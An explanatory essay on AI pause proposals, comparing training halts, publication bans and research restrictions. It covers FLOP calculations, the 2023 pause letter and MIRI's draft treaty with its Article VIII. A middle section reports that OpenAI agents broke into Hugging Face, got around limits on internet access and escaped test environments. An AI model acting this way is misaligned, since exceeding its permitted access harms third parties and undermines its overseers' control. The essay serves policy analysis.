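# Halting frontier AI training and restricting AI research: what each measure forbids

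## What a training halt forbids and what a publication ban forbids

A halt on frontier AI training forbids the very large computations that produce new models more capable than any before them. A ban on publishing AI research forbids anyone from releasing the specified findings, though whoever made them may go on using them. A government could adopt either measure without the other, but some proposals for a halt include both, along with a restriction on the research itself.

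The signatories of the 2023 open letter on "giant AI experiments" wanted a halt on its own. The Future of Life Institute (2023), which organised the letter, wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* that it did not imply a ban on all AI research and development. The closest precedent for controlling information without a halt is nuclear secrecy. Under the "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons counted as secret from the moment someone produced it, but the United States continued to build the weapons.

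The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers human extinction the likely result of superhuman AI built with present methods, proposed the combined version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty for it. Article IV limits training and Article VIII limits research (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its annotators advise against interim steps that would let AI research and development continue.

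### Training, inference, weights and FLOP

A current AI model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a strength, set by a number called a weight. ("Parameters" also covers a few other learned numbers, but the two terms are nearly interchangeable in arguments about compute limits.) Training is the computation that sets the weights from data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main phases. In pre-training, developers run enormous quantities of text, images or audio through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in response to the network's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the result for particular uses and needs less computation.

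A training halt by itself does not restrict inference, which means running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question, without changing its weights. In *What's in a Pause?*, a contribution to an online debate about pausing AI, David Manheim (2023) reported wide agreement that a moratorium would not withdraw existing systems. This leaves a gap if existing systems are already dangerous. Scher and colleagues concede that controls on training come too late once someone has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm merely by running. A training halt also leaves room for some progress, as Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computation during inference.

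Releasing a model's weights differs from releasing a paper on how to build it. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without repeating the training, while a reader of the paper would still need the chips and money to train it.

Most proposals for a halt need a threshold that separates forbidden training runs from permitted ones, and they usually set it in FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a run, whereas a chip's speed is the number it performs per second. The Future of Life Institute defended the use of training compute by saying that most researchers consider it a good proxy for how powerful a model is. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) bases its whole moratorium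 on this measure.

For the standard design of language model there is a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) explain the factor of six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, the network performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more.

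Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12), or 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The second model needs 150 times the computation because it has 10 times the parameters and 15 times the data.

The MIRI draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP. A halt with that cap would allow the run with 7 billion parameters, which uses about a twenty-fourth of that amount, but stop the run with 70 billion, which uses more than six times the cap. Even the larger run is modest by current standards. By MIRI's count, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025.

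Whether a run crosses the line depends on both the model's parameters and its training data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) lists a model of 67 billion parameters that needs about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 1.7 trillion tokens. The halt would allow this run, although the model is nearly as large as the forbidden one above. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the same formula to assign duties, not prohibitions, to developers under the EU's AI Act. In their worked examples, training a model of 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while training a model with six times as many parameters on far less data takes only 7.5 × 10^22. Developers could easily evade a halt that counted only parameters by training smaller models for longer.

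An inspector who knows nothing about the model can calculate the same total from the hardware. The European Commission multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. On its figures for NVIDIA's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, with half of that achieved), a thousand H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over 23 days.

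The formula has limits that matter near a threshold. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which activate only part of the network for each token, so *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study that estimates the emissions of AI training, counts only the active parameters. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model produces attempts and the developer's software rewards the good ones, adds inference to training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass for generating each attempt, another for checking it against a reference model, and the usual six operations for the update, or roughly ten operations per parameter per token. The plain formula would therefore undercount such a run. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent. A margin of that size would not change the result for the run with 70 billion parameters,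 but it could for a run planned at 95 per cent of the cap.

### One idea, five stages

Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Limits on computation and limits on information both affect it. To see how, suppose a researcher at an AI company thinks of a way to train language models to the same performance with a quarter of the compute.

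The first stage, idea and theory, needs no chips. The researcher works out on paper why the method should succeed and perhaps proves something about a simplified case.

The researcher then runs small experiments, training small models with the old method and the new one and comparing them. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model of 400 million parameters needs about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, which takes about ten hours on a single H100 at the speed the Commission assumes. One run at the cap would use as much computation as more than fifty thousand such experiments. Developers might not even have to count these experiments, because the Commission tells them that they need not count computation that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans, such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques.

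Then the company uses the method in a large training run. It now needs about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, instead of 6.3 × 10^24, to match the model with 70 billion parameters.

The fourth stage is releasing the paper and code, which lets any competent laboratory copy the method. The fifth is releasing the weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run and adapt the finished model. The order can vary, as researchers often publish after the small experiments and leave the large run to somebody else. Many companies never reach the last two stages.

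Four measures could interrupt this sequence: a training halt, a publication ban, a research restriction, and weight controls. A research restriction forbids or supervises the research itself, whether or not anyone publishes the results. Weight controls forbid releasing a model's weights or require whoever holds them to keep them secure.

| Stage | Training halt | Publication ban | Research restriction | Control on weights |
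|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea and theory | Allows | Allows | Stops, if the rule covers the topic | Allows |
| Small experiments | Allows, below the threshold | Allows | Stops, if the rule covers the topic | Allows |
| Large training run | Stops | Allows | Stops runs that test or use a restricted method | Allows |
| Release of paper and code | Allows | Stops | Stops only if the rule also bars sharing | Allows |
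| Release of weights | Allows, for models that already exist | Allows, unless the ban names weights | Allows | Stops |

The table shows each measure in its pure form and does not summarize any law. Actual proposals mix the measures. Article VIII of MIRI's treaty covers several cells of the table because it bars signatories from conducting, assisting, encouraging or sharing prohibited research. It lets a milder category, controlled research, continue under monitoring and review. The article covers algorithms, more efficient AI chips and methods of training across scattered computers. The treaty's inspectors would also check that medium-sized runs below the cap use only approved methods. A run that used the invented method would fail that check even if it complied with the FLOP limit.

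A training halt prevents the creation of new model weights above the threshold, but it doesn't restrict weights already on a company's servers. Manheim listed whether to ban the open release of models among the questions that supporters of a moratorium had yet to settle.

### What each measure leaves open

Under a pure training halt, the researcher may publish the idea, but nobody may use it at scale. Other groups can test it on small models, and knowledge accumulates while the large clusters do other work. This appeals to people who value open science. However, the cap limits the number of operations, and the new method achieves more with the same number. If the method cuts the required compute to a quarter, matching the 70-billion-parameter model still takes more than 10^24 FLOP. A second discovery of the same strength would reduce that to about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and a run that the halt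 was meant to stop would become legal without any change in the rule.

Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, while MIRI would restrict the research that produces them. Methods published during a halt would also remain available when it ends, so every company could then apply several years of accumulated ideas at once. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a survey of the debate to which Manheim contributed, calls a similar jump from faster and cheaper chips "compute overhang".

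Under a pure publication ban, by contrast, the researcher's employer may use the idea at scale in secret. It can train the same model with a quarter of the computation or, more plausibly, use its whole computing budget to train a model that would take its rivals four times as much computation. The ban slows those rivals until they rediscover the method or somebody leaks it, but it does not slow the leading company and may widen its lead. Outside scientists, including those who study safety, can no longer see how the strongest models work. Ordinary commercial secrecy already has much the same effect, except that a company may reveal its own secrets whenever it likes.

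The choice between a training halt and a publication ban depends a good deal on what one fears. A publication ban that lets the leading company carry on does little for someone who thinks the first sufficiently powerful model will be a disaster, whoever builds it. If the main worry is that many small groups will acquire a dangerous recipe, a halt that leaves the recipe in the open literature helps little once those groups can get the computation it needs.

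One view is that governments can stop large training runs without restricting research. MIRI holds that a halt cannot last unless it restricts research as well. Critics of a pause, such as Nora Belrose (whose essay Astral Codex Ten summarises), hold that stopping training already restricts research, because safety researchers need advanced models to study and would have to seek official approval for their work. Another view is that governments should let training continue but control sensitive information, from training methods to weights.

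Manheim concluded from the 2023 debate that most of the disagreement over a pause was about predictions rather than values. Much of the disagreement among these four views is also about predictions: how quickly better algorithms erode a fixed limit on compute, which of the five stages existing law can reach, and how far free-speech doctrine in the United States allows a government to block publication. Another question is whether one government could tell if another was complying, since a large training run needs thousands of chips but a theorem can be worked out in a notebook.

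## The view that large training runs can stop while research stays free

People who would halt large training runs but leave research alone hold that the danger comes from building very large systems, that few organisations can build them, and that a narrow rule can therefore stop the danger without restricting everyone else. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) objects to a "dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Emergent capabilities are abilities that appear as models grow, without anyone having designed them. The Institute added that its call concerned only "a very small pool of actors".

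Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who directs the Institute, explains in *Keep the Future Human* why the pool is so small. The only way developers know to make powerful general AI is to run enormous computations on neural networks. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the necessary chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of those chips. Software costs almost nothing to copy and easily crosses borders, so a government that wants to stop dangerous AI should control the hardware, which it can count.

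Another reason to keep research going is that a halt without it may not be worthwhile. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a rough calculation in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1 per cent. Assuming safe superintelligence would end both risks, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks that is easy to achieve for some years, but he expects the reduction to come largely from alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend) on real AI systems. A halt that stopped this research would lose most of the benefit of delay while still leaving people exposed to the other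 two risks for longer.

He grants that someone frightened enough of accidental breakthroughs might prefer to do no such research during a halt. He also says a halt may not last for decades, partly because algorithmic research is hard to restrict verifiably. This is a problem for both sides, because a research ban would be hard to enforce, but a halt would be hard to sustain without one.

### The 2023 letter and its critics

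By early May 2023, 27,565 people had signed the letter. They called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

The signatories wanted other AI development to continue, with researchers working to make existing systems more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy and loyal. They also wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, and governments to fund technical safety research. These proposals would redirect research without forbidding any of it. The letter contains nothing about publishing papers, and its closest provision to a control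 on information is a request for systems to track leaks of models.

Much of the press described a broader pause than the open letter requested. Fortune (2023) reported a call for a six-month moratorium on "the development of advanced A.I. systems". Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio then directed, was more careful, noting in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* that the signatories had not asked for a halt to all AI development.

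In the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom the Future of Life Institute consulted on the letter, responded to people who thought the letter banned AI research. He said that developers had produced a powerful technology before anyone had produced regulation for it, and that slow-moving governments needed time to catch up. This seems right as a reading of the letter, although Russell's summary, a pause on "the development and release of still more powerful models", is broader than the text. A company that had already finished training a successor to GPT-4 could have released it without breaking the pause as written.

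The letter was less clear about which training runs the pause would cover and how long it would last. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders could not tell whether a planned run would exceed it. The Institute replied that a pause could apply to runs above some compute threshold, but it did not name one.

The Institute reassured people worried about foreign competition that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. It also conceded that the governance work the pause was meant to make room for would take longer than six months. Both statements are plausible, but the reassurance doesn't apply to a pause long enough to finish that work. The laboratories did not agree to the pause, and governments did not impose one.

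### A ceiling that falls

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME the same month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wanted states to shut down the large computer clusters, track every AI chip sold and, as a last resort, destroy a rogue data centre from the air. They would also cap the computation anyone may use for training and lower the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient.

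For all its severity, the article contains no ban on research or publication. The falling ceiling even presupposes that researchers will go on improving their methods, or there would be no need to lower it. Yudkowsky gave no figures, but the rule has a simple form. If better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by a factor r each year, then holding the strongest permitted model at the same level for t years requires

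ceiling after t years = starting ceiling / r^t

Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which r was about 2.5. With that value, MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 10^22 after five years and about 1.7 × 10^19 after twelve. The latter is less compute than the small experiment described earlier, which runs on a single H100 chip for ten hours. If r were only 1.5, the limit would take about 27 years to fall that far.

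A ceiling on training compute that falls over time restricts only a handful of companies at first, but eventually restricts anyone who can rent a chip. The claim that a narrow rule spares everyone else is therefore true at the start, and how long it stays true depends on how fast algorithms improve. A fixed ceiling would continue to spare everyone else, but it would become less effective over time.

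In the March 2025 edition, Aguirre proposes limiting training to 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's cap and more than any developer had used at the time. The computation used for trial models that researchers discard on their own judgement does not count towards the total for the model they keep, so exploratory work is largely unrestricted. Companies would register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and features built into the chips could report how much computation a cluster had done or require fresh permission to continue.

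He also limits running a model to 10^20 FLOP per second, which by his rough conversion is the output of about 100,000 H100s. A cluster working at this speed would use up the training allowance in about 116 days. This second limit takes his plan beyond a pure training halt.

Aguirre's proposal also restricts some research. A developer would need approval of a safety plan before training any system that combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence, even below the compute cap. In a footnote, he suggests forbidding work that is dangerous in itself, such as building systems that replicate themselves, improve themselves without human help, or deceive people on purpose. Safety researchers sometimes train small deceptive models to study deception, so a broad version of that ban could stop the kind of research he wants to protect. His main provisions contain no rule on publishing. He admits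 that if the image-recognition rate held for the most capable systems, a compute limit would not be useful for long.

### Two statements that leave research out

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates to 22 October 2025, sets no compute threshold. The full text, given in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), is a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks.

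The text mentions neither research nor publication, and "development" could be read broadly or narrowly. Russell, who signed this one too, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), another signatory, took it to be compatible with no pause in AI development over the next few years. Someone who thinks a few more theoretical advances would produce superintelligence could just as honestly read it as covering theory. The requirement for a broad scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe does favour open research, because scientists can hardly reach one unless they can do safety research and read one another's results.

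*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from frontier lab employees, asked for less. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that this is not a call for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) found the language careful and slightly vague, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* says it was broad enough for OpenAI and Anthropic to endorse.

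This letter, too, contains nothing on publication, and it mentions research only as something that AI companies may soon automate. The signatories fear that AI systems doing AI research will speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Such systems work through inference, so they could keep looking for better algorithms during a halt on large training runs. Pacing "automated AI development" would therefore probably mean limiting some research, at least when machines do it. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, remarked that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder. A cap on FLOP would not make them harder to find.

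| Proposal | What it would stop | Research | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 letter | Training beyond GPT-4, for at least six months | Redirected towards safety and reliability, with no ban | No mention |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | All large training runs, under a falling ceiling | No ban; better algorithms are a reason to lower the ceiling | No mention |
| *Keep the Future Human*, 2025 edition | Training above 10^27 FLOP and inference above 10^20 FLOP per second | Mostly free, but some dangerous lines of work forbidden | No rule in the main provisions |
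| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No mention | No mention |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Nothing yet | Mentioned only as something AI may automate | No mention |

An empty cell does not mean that the proposal commits to leaving research or publication free. Yudkowsky's article did not include a restriction on research, but his organisation later wrote the draft treaty, which does.

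### Can one company stop alone?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the mood in the industry that July: a slowdown might soon be necessary, but no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. To avoid this outcome, New York legislators urged the laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September.

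Carlsmith doubts that the comparison fits. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a country expects a 50 per cent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. The country has reason to race if its rival is racing. But if the rival has stopped, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and stopping may be the better choice even for a selfish country. A halt could then hold because each side believes that the other has stopped. Carlsmith accepts that a government or company that doesn't believe in the danger would race regardless.

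OpenAI stopped some of its work unilaterally more than once. In July 2026 its agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. By the end of that month, Axios had reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers.

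The August measure was close to a pure training halt, though OpenAI drew the line by type of training rather than by FLOP. The next measure was much wider. In late September OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked it instead to incidents over the summer.

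Evaluations are experiments that laboratories use to find out what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. Much safety research on advanced models also requires letting them use tools. By pausing both evaluations and tool use, OpenAI stopped a good deal of research on the systems it most needed to learn about. It did so because its agents had caused harm during training and testing. The 2023 signatories worried mainly about models that did not exist yet, and a rule against building those models can still allow experiments on existing ones. But when the existing models are the danger, a halt that allows experiments on them leaves much of that danger in place.

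OpenAI continued to publish research while its training was paused. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Meanwhile, Reuters had relayed a Wall Street Journal report, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the company was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI set no date for restarting training, but said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

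These pauses show that a company can stop training and keep publishing, but they are much weaker evidence about whether such an arrangement can last. A company that slows down alone while it is ahead is "burning a lead", as Carlsmith calls it, and has only as much time as its lead provides. OpenAI could also define the pause, grant exceptions and end it as it saw fit, which no company could do under a treaty.

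### The recombinant DNA moratorium

When critics asked whether there was a precedent for such a halt, the Future of Life Institute pointed to the biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues had published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, that asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. The first was giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they do not naturally carry. The second was joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

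Biologists went on discussing the techniques and hazards openly, and reporters attended the Asilomar meeting the following February. The participants replaced the moratorium with rules that required stricter containment for experiments judged riskier, and they kept a few experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976. The Institute credits the episode with huge progress in biotechnology afterwards.

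The biologists' moratorium is a good precedent for scientists agreeing to stop something specific, discussing it publicly and starting again under rules. It is a poor precedent for stopping training while research stays free, because the biologists stopped research, and the experiments themselves were the hazard. The same problem applies to the 2023 letter's other precedents, which are human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics. The moratorium was a narrow research restriction without a publication ban, and OpenAI's pause on evaluations resembles it more closely than the 2023 letter does.

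Pausing was also easier for the biologists. Most worked in universities on public money, so their funders could make safety rules a condition of their grants. Frontier AI companies fund their own experiments and, as the Institute acknowledged, feel competitive pressure to continue even if they would like a pause. The biologists also had a workable way to restart within months, because methods for containing microbes already existed. By contrast, OpenAI's agents got out of test environments that their developers had built to contain them.

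Berg and his colleagues also defined the forbidden experiments by the kinds of genes involved, so a paper on a cheaper way to splice DNA could make those experiments easier, but they would still be forbidden. A compute cap defines forbidden training runs by how much compute they use, so a published method that reduces the compute needed can bring a run under the cap.

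## The view that a lasting halt must also restrict research

If better methods can bring a forbidden training run under a compute cap, governments can keep lowering the cap or try to stop people from finding the methods. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want them to stop this research. Their draft agreement, released in November 2025 and followed by a conference version in July 2026, remains the most detailed statement of the view that a halt cannot last without limits on research. When they announced the draft, they warned that the halt could last for decades. The limits on research would presumably last as long.

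The agreement would start with the United States and China, which would sit on an Executive Council where each has a veto. A staff of specialists, the Coalition Technical Body, would write the detailed rules and coordinate inspections. Other countries could join later.

### Two thresholds and a limit on chips

The draft sorts training runs into three bands. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling the authorities. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must report the run in advance and give the Technical Body access to all the code and data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and the run may use only methods on an approved list. Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.

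Existing models face a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP for any further training. Many of them took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and some have weights that anyone can download. Scher and colleagues think governments cannot stop people from running these models but can stop people from modifying them heavily. The Technical Body could grant exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

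The cap is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models by what they can do, but they count operations because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

A cap on operations is hard to enforce unless governments know where the chips are. The draft would therefore give each government 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a facility that inspectors can visit. It measures other chips in "H100-equivalents", so buying a different brand would not avoid the rule. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect most hobbyists.

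The number 16 comes from a calculation of how much training a small cluster could do unobserved. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that is twice as fast as the 16-bit format in the European Commission's example. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer achieves half of that peak, which they call realistic but optimistic:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

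10^22 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about 7.3 days

10^24 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about 2 years

Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore reach the reporting threshold in a week, possibly without inspectors ever finding out. Reaching the prohibited threshold would take two years, which Scher and colleagues consider somewhat impractical. This delay is the main protection against small clusters, and it shrinks whenever someone finds a way to train the same model with less compute.

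### Article VIII

Article VIII restricts research that "would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance". ASI is artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The article lists four categories:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed to develop it
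- ways of training across scattered computers that would allow superintelligence to be built outside monitored facilities, and training methods designed to evade the FLOP thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The Technical Body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and make it available for review. They would have to refrain from banned research and prevent anyone in their territory from doing it. The draft does not assign any of the four categories to either class, so a researcher with a faster training algorithm could not tell from the article whether the work would be reviewed or penalized. The Technical Body could also change the boundary, and its Director-General could do so immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would pose a security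 risk.

Research on particular applications remains legal as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The article encourages work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, new materials, climate models and robots for specific tasks.

Paragraph 4 bars governments from assisting, encouraging or sharing banned research. Its eight examples are funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration. The list is long because a project can span several countries. A company in one country could hire someone in another to operate chips in a third, and Scher and colleagues want each government to be responsible for its part.

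Publication is therefore only one of the prohibited acts. A mathematician who completed banned research and showed it to no one would still have done something her government had promised to prevent. Deleting "publishing" from paragraph 4 would change little, because the duty not to share the research and the ban on conducting it would remain. Paragraph 4 does not, however, apply to controlled research. The draft does not forbid publishing such work, but it also does not guarantee a right to publish it after review.

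"Teaching" is harder to interpret. The article seems to be about new work, and a lecturer explaining a method from a ten-year-old textbook does not advance anything. But the article does not explicitly protect knowledge that is already public.

Restrictions on publication may still matter most in practice. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start by restricting the publication and funding of research, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

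The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a broader version of the same article. This version, *Article VIII* of the site's draft treaty, restricts any improvement to frontier methods that would raise capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. It omits the words "significantly" and "dramatically" and the exemption for applications, so it would restrict more research. The draft is described in the site's introduction as an illustrative example by people who are not policymakers.

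### Five cases at the boundary

Suppose a researcher proves that a new procedure would train language models to the same performance with a quarter of the compute. Article VIII covers improvements that would dramatically reduce the compute needed, and it does not distinguish proofs from programs. It gives no figure for "dramatically", but a fourfold saving probably qualifies, since Scher and colleagues treat a threefold saving as an average year's progress for the whole field. A 5 per cent saving is much less clear, because it is hardly dramatic, yet their commentary says the ban would need to cover all research that might make AIs more efficient to train.

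An interpretability study investigates what a network's internal numbers represent and how they produce its behaviour. Article VIII does not mention such studies, or safety research in general, and the draft's exception for safety evaluations concerns training runs. A study that only explains an existing model would presumably be legal, because it does not make any model more capable. But a study that shows why a network learns slowly may also show how to make it learn faster, and the restriction could then apply even though the researcher was only interested in safety. Scher and colleagues have good reason to protect this work, because one of their suggested conditions for ending the halt is a strong field of alignment research with years of success behind it. An explicit exemption would help, although companies might then relabel capabilities work as interpretability.

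The text is much clearer about a medical imaging model, because it lists medical diagnosis as an example of unrestricted work. The training rules still apply, so a hospital that needed more than 10^22 FLOP would have to seek approval and use listed methods, unless the Technical Body had granted an exception for medical technology. By inference, the hospital could also lose the exemption for part of its work if its engineers found a training method that improved general-purpose models.

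A decentralised training method that would let people build superintelligence outside monitored facilities is the easiest case to classify, because Article VIII names that kind of research. If the method lost nothing to slow connections, a hundred separate clusters of 16 H100s could together perform 10^24 operations in about a week, while one cluster would take two years. The chip rule already treats chips that are networked to work together as a single cluster, so this run would be illegal anyway. Article VIII would also restrict inventing the method. It probably does not cover a technique that only works inside one monitored data centre. A technique that lets hospitals train a joint model without pooling their patients' records is harder to classify, because it might also help somebody link hidden clusters.

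A philosophical paper on whether machines could be conscious would probably not be restricted. The draft doesn't mention philosophy, but it restricts research based on whether it contributes to superintelligence, and such a paper normally doesn't. A theory of how minds form concepts could be restricted if it were precise enough for someone to program. Article VIII extends to kinds of AI other than machine learning. According to the commentary, governments might restrict brain-inspired AI, connectomics (mapping the connections between nerve cells) and "GOFAI" (the older approach of programming explicit rules and symbols) if these fields seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Under the version on the book's website, the theory could be restricted simply because of its subject.

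### Why theory falls within the rule

The training rules limit the number of operations, which inspectors can measure. Article VIII instead restricts research according to what it would make possible. It has no minimum amount of compute and no exemption for theory, because an idea that reduces the compute needed for training has the same effect whether someone found it with a thousand chips or on paper.

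A rule meant to stop algorithmic progress has to cover theory as well as experiments, because many of the ideas begin as theory. If it covered only experiments, a theorist could publish a more efficient training method and anyone could test it on a small cluster that nobody monitors.

Restricting research is difficult because someone has to judge its effects before anyone knows them. Scher and colleagues gave up on predicting what a model will be able to do and count FLOP as a proxy, but they have no such proxy for research. For example, researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017 and tested it mainly on machine translation. Because translation is a specific application, a reviewer applying Article VIII at the time could reasonably have allowed the work.

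Scher and colleagues hope that the restrictions can be narrow, which would require reviewers to predict the consequences of ideas better than anyone can predict the abilities of models. A cautious reviewer would restrict a lot of harmless work to catch an advance as important as the transformer, and a lenient one would probably miss it.

Later work has not settled which research to restrict. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with the MIRI draft but leaves the choice of research to restrict out of its scope. Proponents of the view have argued in detail for restricting some research, but they do not yet have a workable account of which research that should be.

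### The reasons for restricting research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". Their claim, which they describe as mainly factual, is that AI improves through both more computing power and better algorithms, so if governments limit only computing power, better algorithms will keep improving capabilities. They give three reasons why this continued improvement would undermine a halt.

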